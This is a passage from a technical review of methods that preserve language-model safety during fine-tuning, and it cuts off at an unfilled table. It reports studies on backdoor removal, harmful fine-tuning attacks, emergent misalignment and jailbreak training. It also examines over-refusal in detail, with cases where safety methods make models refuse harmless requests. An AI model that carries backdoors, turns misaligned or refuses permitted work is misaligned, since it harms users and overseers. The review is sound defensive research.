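In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model mislabel texts, and did measure accuracy on clean inputs. Antidote had almost no effect on the backdoor in any of the six Llama tests. It worked best on Qwen-4B trained to sort encyclopedia entries by topic, where the backdoor's success rate fell by 55 percentage points, but accuracy on clean entries also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%. They suspect that pruning had weakened the model's output in general rather than removing the backdoor. They could have tested this with a few benchmarks unrelated to the task, but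 for Antidote they report only task accuracy and attack success.

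## Can a penalty on change stop a model from learning a new task?

Pruning and merging repair a model after it has learned its task, while a KL penalty works during training. It raises the loss whenever the model's output probabilities move away from those of the aligned model, but some tasks require them to move away. In the clearest test so far, a model trained with a KL penalty learned nothing measurable from thousands of examples, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples worked.

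### How the penalty works

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the task cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. A KL penalty adds a second term:

loss = task cross-entropy + λ × KL(fine-tuned model ‖ aligned model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position in an answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v:

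KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

Here p comes from the model in training and q from the aligned model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and large when the model in training gives high probability to tokens that the aligned model gives almost none. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has no term for safety, so the penalty applies to both a new way of writing dates and a lost refusal.

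A simplified illustration, which doesn't come from any of the studies below, gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that the answer is one token and that only two outcomes exist, right and wrong. The aligned model gives the right token probability q. Training then settles at the p that minimizes

−log p + λ × [p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

logit p = logit q + 1 ÷ (λp)

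where logit p means log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Without the penalty, p would approach 1. With it, p stops at these values:

| Probability in the aligned model (q) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | over 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty has little effect on learning a token if the aligned model already gives it a probability of at least 1 in 100. But it matters for a one-in-a-million token, and most answers need several tokens. A model that gets each of five such tokens right with probability 0.69 gets the whole answer right only about 15% of the time. The penalty's effect on learning therefore depends less on the task's difficulty than on how low a probability the aligned model gives the right answers.

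The order of the two models also matters. With KL(q ‖ p) in place of KL(p ‖ q), the same algebra gives p = (1 + λq) ÷ (1 + λ). For the one-in-a-million token, p is 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 1, a much milder restriction. The penalties in two papers can therefore restrict learning to very different degrees, even if both are called a "KL penalty" and use the same λ.

### Arithmetic with swapped signs

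Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the KL penalty on a task designed to conflict with what the model already knows. They were mainly concerned with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This damage is broader than a loss of refusals, but the defences are of the same kind. The researchers also checked whether each defence let the model learn harmless tasks.

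Their dataset, OpSwap, consists of expressions to simplify, such as (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2. In tier 0, the signs have their usual meanings and the answer is 10. In tier 1, + means multiply and × means add, so the answer is 8. Tier 2 also swaps − and ÷, and tier 3 rotates the meanings of all four signs. The arithmetic stays easy, but the model has to give answers that would normally be wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA and compared the KL penalty, at λ = 0.1, with four other approaches:

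- **Feature-space regularization** (a method called LDIFS) penalizes the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, here in every fifth layer.
- **Persona-vector steering** first records the model's activations when it follows an instruction to be evil and when it follows one to be helpful. The difference is the "evil" vector, which the researchers add to the activations during training and leave out afterwards. Since the vector already supplies the bad trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
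- **Inoculation prompting** applies the same idea in words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- **Interleaving** is replay with harmless general examples, here an extra 5%. An improved version selects examples that misaligned models find much less probable than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

In the table, misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over four harmful training sets. The other columns give accuracy after harmless training. All figures are percentages.

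| Method | Misalignment | OpSwap, usual signs | OpSwap, altered signs (average of three tiers) | Faroese questions | GSM8K, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-space regularization | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 | Not tested |
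| Persona vector | 0.8 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 66.0 or 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 | Not tested |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three altered tiers, not far below the 41% it had scored on normal arithmetic before fine-tuning. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before fine-tuning.

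On arithmetic with the usual signs, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning slightly lowered the model's score, while the KL penalty raised it to 48.2%. Researchers who tested only normal arithmetic would have concluded that the penalty helps.

The result on the altered tiers is worse than the illustration above suggests, since even a probability of 0.69 per token should produce some correct answers. The aligned model may have given the right tokens a probability far below one in a million, or the model may have learned something that exact-match scoring missed. The paper doesn't report these probabilities, and its OpSwap experiments used only one value of λ.

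Each OpSwap score also comes from a single run. Among the methods that taught the task, tier 1 scores ranged from 28.5% to 36.7%, and differences of that size may be mostly chance. But chance can't plausibly explain why one method left the model scoring about zero on all three altered tiers when every other method taught it the task.

Feature-space regularization didn't reduce performance on the altered tiers, but it didn't prevent misalignment either. It had almost no effect at any strength the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 1. Its good OpSwap score is therefore little evidence of how much such a penalty would hurt performance at a strength that made the model safer.

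### Is there a strength that works?

A weaker KL penalty would presumably have let the model learn more of OpSwap. The study doesn't report this, but it does report how λ affects learning from the four harmful training sets, which contain insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The researchers measured misalignment in general conversation. They also asked new questions in the same field as the training data and measured how often the model gave the kind of bad answers it had been trained on. They counted these bad answers as successful learning, because an ideal defence would stop the bad behaviour from spreading without blocking the narrow task.

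| λ | General misalignment (%) | Trained behaviour (%) | Share of gain retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 101 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 52 |
| 0.3 | under 0.1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 | under 0.1 | 2.3 | 3 |

These are averages over the four datasets, again from single runs. At λ = 0.03 the model learned nearly everything but kept more than half of its general misalignment. At λ = 0.1 it lost almost all of that misalignment but also about half of the learning. None of the five settings achieved both aims.

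A company offering fine-tuning might not want its customers' models to learn dangerous medical advice, so the lost learning in this table is not obviously a drawback. At λ = 0.1, the penalty also reduced the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 18% to about 1%. But the same setting stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, which was harmless. Kaczér and colleagues note that the penalty applies regardless of what kind of behaviour is changing.

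### Faroese, and maths by reinforcement learning

The researchers also used a more realistic task than teaching a model to add when it sees a multiplication sign. They fine-tuned the model to answer reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that models rarely encounter in post-training. The model answered none of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. It answered 44.55% correctly after fine-tuning with the KL penalty, compared with 41.60% after ordinary fine-tuning.

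That three-point lead comes from a single run, but it is probably more than noise, because five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. According to the paper's text, the methods that improved on ordinary fine-tuning did so consistently when rerun, but the table of reruns includes only persona vectors and inoculation prompting.

One possible reason the penalty blocked swapped arithmetic but not Faroese is that the Faroese questions are extractive, so the answer is a phrase from the passage in the prompt. A model can assign those words a fairly high probability and still score zero if it puts them in a longer sentence, because only an exact match counts. To succeed, it may have needed mainly to copy the right phrase and stop. If the aligned model already gave the right tokens a probability of 1 in 100 or better, a penalty with λ = 0.1 would have little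 effect. Measuring those probabilities before training would test this explanation and take little computing power.

An unfamiliar task does not always require answers that are improbable under the aligned model. A KL penalty is most likely to interfere with learning tasks that give familiar symbols or words new meanings, such as a company's query language that reuses standard SQL keywords for different operations, or a hospital's colour codes that reverse the usual ones. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often real tasks are like this.

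Their last experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 1,000 GSM8K problems, a judge model scored them for correctness and format, and training made the better answers more likely. This raised accuracy from 66.33% to 90.66%. With the KL penalty the results depended on its strength:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain retained (%) |
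|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 87.7 | 88 |
| 0.3 | 78.3 | 49 |
| 1 | 61.3 | Below zero |

These are averages over three seeds, but on only 100 test problems. At 90% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of three points, so the loss at a strength of 0.1 may be chance. The losses of 12 and 29 points at the higher strengths are too large to be chance. A strong enough KL penalty can therefore prevent a model from improving at ordinary school maths, even when no signs are swapped.

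Persona-vector steering did much worse in the reinforcement learning experiment than in the others. It had the best Faroese score of all and averaged 48.9% over five seeds. But with reinforcement learning, the model scored 66.0% at the weaker of two steering strengths, no better than before training, and 38.3% at the stronger one. Results also varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of about ten points.

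This may be because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own practice answers while the vector is distorting its activations. If those answers are mostly bad, there is little good behaviour to reward. In ordinary fine-tuning the example answers are fixed, so the vector affects only how the weights adjust to them. Inoculation prompting and interleaving did no visible harm under the same conditions. A company that offers both kinds of training would need to test its safety method with each.

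### Limiting the penalty to the first few words

If a penalty on every token blocks too much learning, one can apply it only to the tokens that matter for safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these are mostly at the very beginning of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to 96% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of them, but to only 2% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

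They therefore designed a training objective that resists change mainly in the first five tokens. It works by shrinking the training signal. If p is the probability that the model in training gives to the right token and q is the aligned model's probability for it, the usual signal for that token is multiplied by

weight = 2 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ q)^β)

At the start p equals q, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The weight then falls as p rises above q. A token that has become ten times as probable as in the aligned model receives 2% of the usual signal with β = 2 and 89% with β = 0.1. Unlike the KL penalty in the illustration, this formula doesn't make p settle below 1, but with β = 2 learning slows so much that the effect may be much the same. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

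They also tried using the same β for every token, which makes their experiment a useful test of how well a model can still learn. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on summarising dialogue (SAMSum), translating questions into database queries (SQL) and solving maths problems (GSM8K). Scores are ROUGE-1 for the first two tasks and accuracy for GSM8K, all in per cent, with the share of gain retained in brackets. The last column shows safety after training on 100 harmful examples instead of these tasks.

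| Training | SAMSum | SQL | GSM8K | Attack success rate after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.5 | 14.9 | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.7 | 99.1 | 41.7 | 88.9 |
| First five tokens | 50.1 (94) | 98.5 (99) | 37.4 (73) | 4.6 |
| β = 0.1 throughout | 51.7 (100) | 99.1 (100) | 39.4 (86) | 86.2 |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 49.8 (93) | 98.6 (99) | 34.8 (57) | 7.2 |
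| β = 2 throughout | 42.5 (65) | 92.6 (92) | 2.1 (below zero) | 0.5 |

With β = 2 for every token, the model became very safe, but its score on maths problems fell from 25.5% before training to 2.1%. The paper calls this a collapse of utility but doesn't explain why the score fell below its starting point. On SQL, the same setting kept 92% of the gain. But ROUGE-1 may have missed errors that would matter to a user, because a query with one wrong condition still shares most of its words with the correct one. Testing only on SQL could have made the most damaging setting look almost harmless.

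Limiting the strong restriction to the first five tokens reduced performance much less. Qi and colleagues describe the resulting utility as comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and this holds for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on all three tasks. Its GSM8K score was 63.6%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2, however, lost more than a quarter of its maths gain, while its attack success rate fell from 3.3% to 2.0%.

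For harmless data, the restriction may not have been necessary at all. The researchers had combined it with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten training steps, and an appendix separates the two. These are the attack success rates and utility scores for Llama-2:

| Training | SAMSum: attack success, utility | SQL: attack success, utility | GSM8K: attack success, utility |
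|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4, 51.7 | 15.4, 99.1 | 3.3, 41.7 |
| Ordinary with warmup | 3.8, 51.9 | 3.3, 99.1 | 2.9, 41.6 |
| Restricted, no warmup | 23.1, 50.2 | 2.0, 98.6 | 3.1, 37.2 |
| Restricted with warmup | 3.2, 50.1 | 3.2, 98.5 | 2.0, 37.4 |

Warmup alone gave nearly all the safety of the full method on all three tasks, with no measurable loss of utility. On SAMSum, the restriction without warmup barely improved safety.

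Another finding in the paper helps to explain this. The aligned model is likely to begin a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training examples start directly with the answer. This mismatch causes very large changes to the model in the first training steps. After ten steps on SAMSum, the success rate of attacks on Llama-2 had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, close to its level after more than 600 steps. Slowing those first steps prevents most of the damage.

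Warmup alone does not defend against an attacker, though. After the model was trained on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 89.4% with warmup alone and 4.6% with warmup and the restriction. A customer with clean data could therefore lose maths accuracy in exchange for protection against harmful examples that their data doesn't contain.

Qi and colleagues also tried hardening Llama-2 before fine-tuning, by training it to return to a refusal even after the first words of a harmful answer. This method does not restrict later learning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the hardened model scored 52.4% on SAMSum, 99.0% on SQL and 42.0% on GSM8K, the same as the original model or slightly better, and its attack success rate stayed below 4% on all three. But harmful fine-tuning still raised that rate to 55%. In these experiments, protecting a model against harmless data did not reduce its ability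 to learn, but the restriction that withstood harmful data did reduce it, at least for Llama-2 on maths.

### When other researchers tried it

Wang and colleagues used the five-token method as a baseline for PACT and found a much larger loss of capability. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. With the five-token restriction, its accuracy ended at 56.0%, slightly below where it started, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 25 points. Llama-3.2-1B kept a quarter of the gain it got from ordinary fine-tuning. The restricted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B beat ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning had added only about two points, so there was little gain to lose.

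Researchers who rerun a competing method may not use its best settings. Part of Qwen's 25-point gain also probably came from format. The smaller Qwen model in the reinforcement-learning experiment already scored 66% before training, so the larger one's 57% surely understates its ability. The first words of a solution often determine how the rest is laid out, so a model forced to keep its usual opening may also keep its usual layout and lose marks as a result. This is a guess, but it fits with how complete the loss was.

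Short answers create a different problem because a restriction on the first five tokens can cover everything the model has to learn, as it does on SST-2 and AG News. The Qwen model kept 59% of the gain on SST-2 and 91% on AG News. Neither task requires labels that contradict the model's usual answers, which would be a much harder test.

PACT restricts the penalty by vocabulary instead of position. It applies the penalty to the 50 tokens that the aligned model favours most over the base model when replying to harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues chose this design because they argue that a strong KL penalty on all tokens would prevent the model from learning its task. They report that the PACT penalty stayed small on task examples throughout training and was much larger on harmful examples, although nobody had labelled the examples. A penalty that is nearly zero on harmless data should interfere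 little with learning from it, which is the main attraction of selective penalties.

However, the PACT paper's own comparison doesn't show the cost that PACT was designed to avoid. On AG News with 10% harmful data, a KL penalty on the full vocabulary gave 89.3% accuracy, about the same as PACT. PACT was far safer, with an attack success rate of 13.5% on the HarmBench prompts, compared with 73.0% for the full penalty. AG News could hardly have revealed a problem with the full penalty's effect on learning, because an aligned model that already sorts most of the news items correctly doesn't have to learn answers it had given a low probability.

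PACT's list of protected tokens suggests which tasks it might make harder to learn. The ten highest-ranked tokens include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "but", "can" and the comma. None is a digit or arithmetic sign, so PACT might well allow a model to learn OpSwap. It could interfere more with tasks that change how a model writes ordinary prose, such as imitating a company's house style. Tests on labels and maths problems don't cover these tasks.

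## Do the methods make models refuse harmless requests?

A low attack success rate can partly reflect over-refusal, which tests with only harmful prompts can't detect. Over-refusal is a particular concern with replay, which often trains the model on refusals while it learns its task. In one recent experiment, replay almost eliminated harmful answers from a Mistral model and barely changed its task scores. But it also made the model refuse two-thirds of a set of difficult harmless requests.

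### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others have a safe target, such as gutting a fish, or a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. The 200 unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones (killing a Python process becomes killing a person), so a model does well only if it can tell the two apart.

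Llama-2-70b-chat, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%. When asked how to kill time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then listed safe ones. An early Mistral model refused almost no safe questions but complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacts more to certain words than to the request.

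XSTest has become easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark generated by language models. One model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, with 600 toxic ones for contrast. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the harmless prompts that several leading models refused.

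Refusal rates on the hard subset are useful for comparing methods, but they greatly overstate how often a model refuses everyday requests. Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are toxic, and the share may be higher in the hard subset, since leading models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

Benchmark developers have to construct such prompts because ordinary ones rarely trigger a refusal, which is also why task tests miss over-refusal. In an extreme example from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a Llama-3 model without safety training and used reinforcement learning to make it refuse harmful requests. The model then refused none of the GSM8K maths problems but 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. When they used ordinary supervised training on the same datasets, the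 model refused 96% of the maths problems too, so a maths test can detect the most extreme over-refusal.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used XSTest but left out its safe prompts, the part that tests for over-refusal. A good safety score is a reason to check for over-refusal, because Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing hard harmless ones.

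### Two ways to use the same replay examples

Kaczér and colleagues used harmless general examples as replay against emergent misalignment, but replay meant to preserve refusals usually contains refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of learning from such examples. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: writing Python code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the replay examples, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying) with helpful answers.

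One option is to train the model on the supplied answers as if they were part of the task. The other is to make the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes its output probabilities, match those of the original model on the replay examples. The full loss is

L = CE(task answers) + β × CE(supplied answers) + α × MSE(logits, original logits)

CE is cross-entropy, and MSE is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two sets of logits. Setting α and β to either 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with supplied answers, logit matching, or both. Logit matching resembles a KL penalty, but it applies only to the replay examples, so the model's answers on the task can still change.

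The table gives results after all three tasks, in per cent. The code score measures how closely the model's code resembles the correct code.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | XSTest, safe prompts refused | OR-Bench-hard, prompts refused | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Mistral | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 54.1 |
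| Mistral | Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Mistral | Logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 53.9 |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama | Original model | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama | Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama | Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama | Logit matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 | 53.7 |

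On Mistral, training on supplied answers cut the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 53.4 points. Logit matching changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. All the replay methods kept at least 98% of the gain in code score, and their scores for summaries and science questions also stayed above the original model's. Someone who saw only the task scores and the attack success rate would choose supplied answers and miss the rise in refusals.

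The loss function helps explain the difference. Logit matching stops changing the model once its logits match the original model's, while cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the supplied refusals towards 1. It does this even though the researchers chose harmful prompts that the original model already refused.

Combining supplied answers with logit matching looks like a good compromise on XSTest but a poor one on OR-Bench-hard. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on Mistral, supplied answers alone added 0.37 points of XSTest refusals for every point of attack success they removed. The combination added 0.23, about the same as logit matching alone. On OR-Bench-hard, supplied answers and the combination both added 0.91 points of refusals for every point removed, while logit matching added 0.62.

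The main contrast is unlikely to be chance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds. On Mistral, the model refused an average of 68% of OR-Bench-hard prompts with supplied answers and 19% with logit matching, with standard deviations under four points. The combined method led to refusals on between 56% and 68% of those prompts in all six task orders. The order mattered much more without replay. Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 20% to 52% and was highest when the science questions came last. One automated judge assigned all the refusal labels, and nobody checked them by hand in this study, but occasional errors could hardly produce a gap of nearly 50 points.

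### When the original model already refuses too much

For Llama, how much over-refusal a method appears to cause depends on the baseline. The original model refused 72% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 11% but raised the attack success rate from 6% to 38%, so it weakened refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. Logit matching undid both changes. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard was 64 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, but almost the same as the original model's.

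Both comparisons are fair. Logit matching didn't cause Llama's over-refusal, but a customer who uses it still gets a model that refuses three-quarters of these harmless prompts, and would have got a more responsive model without it. The method preserves the original model's behavior, including its mistakes. The original Mistral answered half of the harmful requests, and logit matching kept most of those harmful answers.

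XSTest shows more clearly that training on supplied answers can make a model like Llama refuse more harmless requests. The original model refused only 5% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on supplied answers raised this to 25%, while logit matching left it unchanged. A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order, gave similar results. Supplied answers raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 79% to 92%, while the combination left them at 79%. The combination's attack success rate was 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for the original model.

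Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA to the models they had fine-tuned without replay. At a threshold of 0.5, it lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. On both measures, this moved the model a little over halfway back to the original. That would be expected if Safe LoRA deletes part of the fine-tuning update, as its formulas suggest, because deleting an update also restores any over-refusal that fine-tuning had removed.

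On Mistral, the same threshold didn't lower the attack success rate. Raising the threshold to 1, which projects every matrix, lowered the rate to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. The researchers didn't measure task scores after the projection, so the experiment can't show how well the models still performed the three tasks. They also trained each later update on an unprojected model, which may have put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage.

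Their measurements of the models' internals are relevant to methods such as RefusalGuard, which penalize changes in directions linked to refusal. They computed a refusal direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, logit matching left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. The similarity was 0.72 with supplied answers and 0.74 with ordinary fine-tuning, although the supplied-answer model gave the fewest harmful answers and the ordinarily fine-tuned model gave the most. Keeping the refusal direction in place is therefore a way to preserve the original behaviour, but a developer can infer little from it about how safe or overcautious the model is.

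### Six methods borrowed from continual learning

*Unforgotten Safety* tested a wider range of methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Its developers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless lookalikes with answers. They then fine-tuned it on film reviews, maths or Python code, with one of these safeguards:

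- **EWC** adds the penalty Σ (λ ÷ 2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)², which pulls each weight θᵢ back to its value in the safety-trained model. Fᵢ is the Fisher score, which IRR also uses to find important weights.
- **LwF** penalizes the squared distance between the two models' final internal activations on the task data, and needs no stored safety examples.
- **A-GEM** compares each training step with the step that would best preserve refusals on stored safety examples. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part.
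- **DER** is logit matching on stored safety examples.
- **Refresh** replays the stored examples and makes the model unlearn a little before each update, so that it doesn't memorize them.
- **MagMax** merges two sets of changes after training. For each weight, it keeps either the change from safety training or the change after task training, whichever is larger.

These are the results with clean task data, in per cent:

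| Method | Attack success rate after maths | GSM8K | SST-2 | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2 | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

The paper describes the losses for DER and A-GEM as less than two points on every task, but on GSM8K they were 2.8 and 2.2 points. It gives no scores from before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate what share of the fine-tuning gain each method kept. EWC cut the code score by more than half but barely changed the maths score, another case in which a method's apparent effect on capability depends on the task chosen.

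The paper reports over-refusal for three safeguards, averaged over XSTest, the full OR-Bench and its hard subset. DER models refused 9% to 16% of the harmless prompts, depending on the task. Models trained with Lisa, an earlier method that also uses safety data, refused 9% to 24%. LwF models refused 1% to 3%, and ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at about 1%.

These are averages, so a rate of 14% could mean 5% on XSTest, 5% on the full OR-Bench and 32% on the hard subset. The paper also doesn't report how often the safety-trained model refused before fine-tuning, so DER may have been restoring old over-refusal, as logit matching did with Llama. The over-refusal tests used models trained on data with 10% harmful examples, which had taught the unprotected model to comply with nearly everything, so its 1% refusal rate is an unrealistically low baseline for a customer with clean data.

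DER's stored examples may matter too. The paper describes them as only unsafe prompts with refusals, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also included harmless prompts. Matching the old logits only on refusals doesn't train the model to keep answering the harmless requests it used to answer.

Of the three methods tested for over-refusal, LwF interfered least with harmless requests, but it had other problems. On Mistral-7B, it scored the lowest of the three on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, with 36.6%, compared with 48.2% for DER and 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-2, it stopped working when the share of harmful data rose to 20%, and the attack success rate jumped to 56%.

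### Why refusals spread

Over-refusal is puzzling because the training data generally contain no wrong labels. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies do little to explain why a model trained on correct labels still rejects harmless requests.

Xue and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate refusal with everything in a harmful request, including the harmless parts. For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also mentions offices and documents and asks for an explanation of steps. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest, so the filing cabinet request became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. Before safety training, a Llama-3 model refused 4% of these harmless versions. After training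 on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96% of looser rewrites that dropped many of the details. Adding about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca reduced these rates to 71% and 45%.

The wording of the safe answers matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each answer into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety answers. These are the shares of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered helpfully, in per cent:

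| Safety answers used in training | XSTest, safe prompts | AdvBench, harmful prompts | MaliciousInstruct, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Removing one stock sentence from 256 examples nearly doubled the share of safe questions that one model answered. The other model, Mistral-7B, went from answering 49% to 75%, but it also complied with 6% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, up from 0%. On four tests with jailbreaks, both models were about as safe as before.

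Models refuse harmless requests partly because the training answers all begin the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of the safe XSTest questions, almost as few as when every explanation began with a refusal. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal raised the figure to 55%. A fixed opening probably makes it easy for the model to learn to respond to alarming words with that phrase and then a warning.

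They tested this by adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", helpful answers to harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. Most other topics changed little, but helpful answers to questions about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose, so the effect sometimes spread beyond the targeted topic.

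Kim and Kim studied initial safety training, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with replay. Doing so would take little work, because a developer can rewrite 500 stored answers in an afternoon with the help of a language model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results. A model fine-tuned on psychologically informed refusals refused only 4% to 9% of XSTest's safe prompts. The original model refused 13%, or 24% when given a safety prompt.

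### What harmless contrast examples give up

Several experiments partly support the view that over-refusal comes from badly chosen training data and that developers can fix it by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the most direct evidence. They raised the share of harmless prompts among the 500 replay examples from 30% to 50% for Mistral, using the combined loss and two task orders.

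In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models to resist jailbreaks. They collected the prompts that most often jailbroke each model and paired them with safe answers the model had given on other attempts. They then repeated the training with one harmless, jailbreak-like prompt for every harmful one. Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca examples with just 248 prompts made from the harmless remainders of their harmful data.

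In the table, "original model" means the model before any of this training, and all figures are percentages. The studies used different test prompts, so only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Study and model | Harmless prompts refused: original model | Without the remedy | With the remedy | Attack success rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
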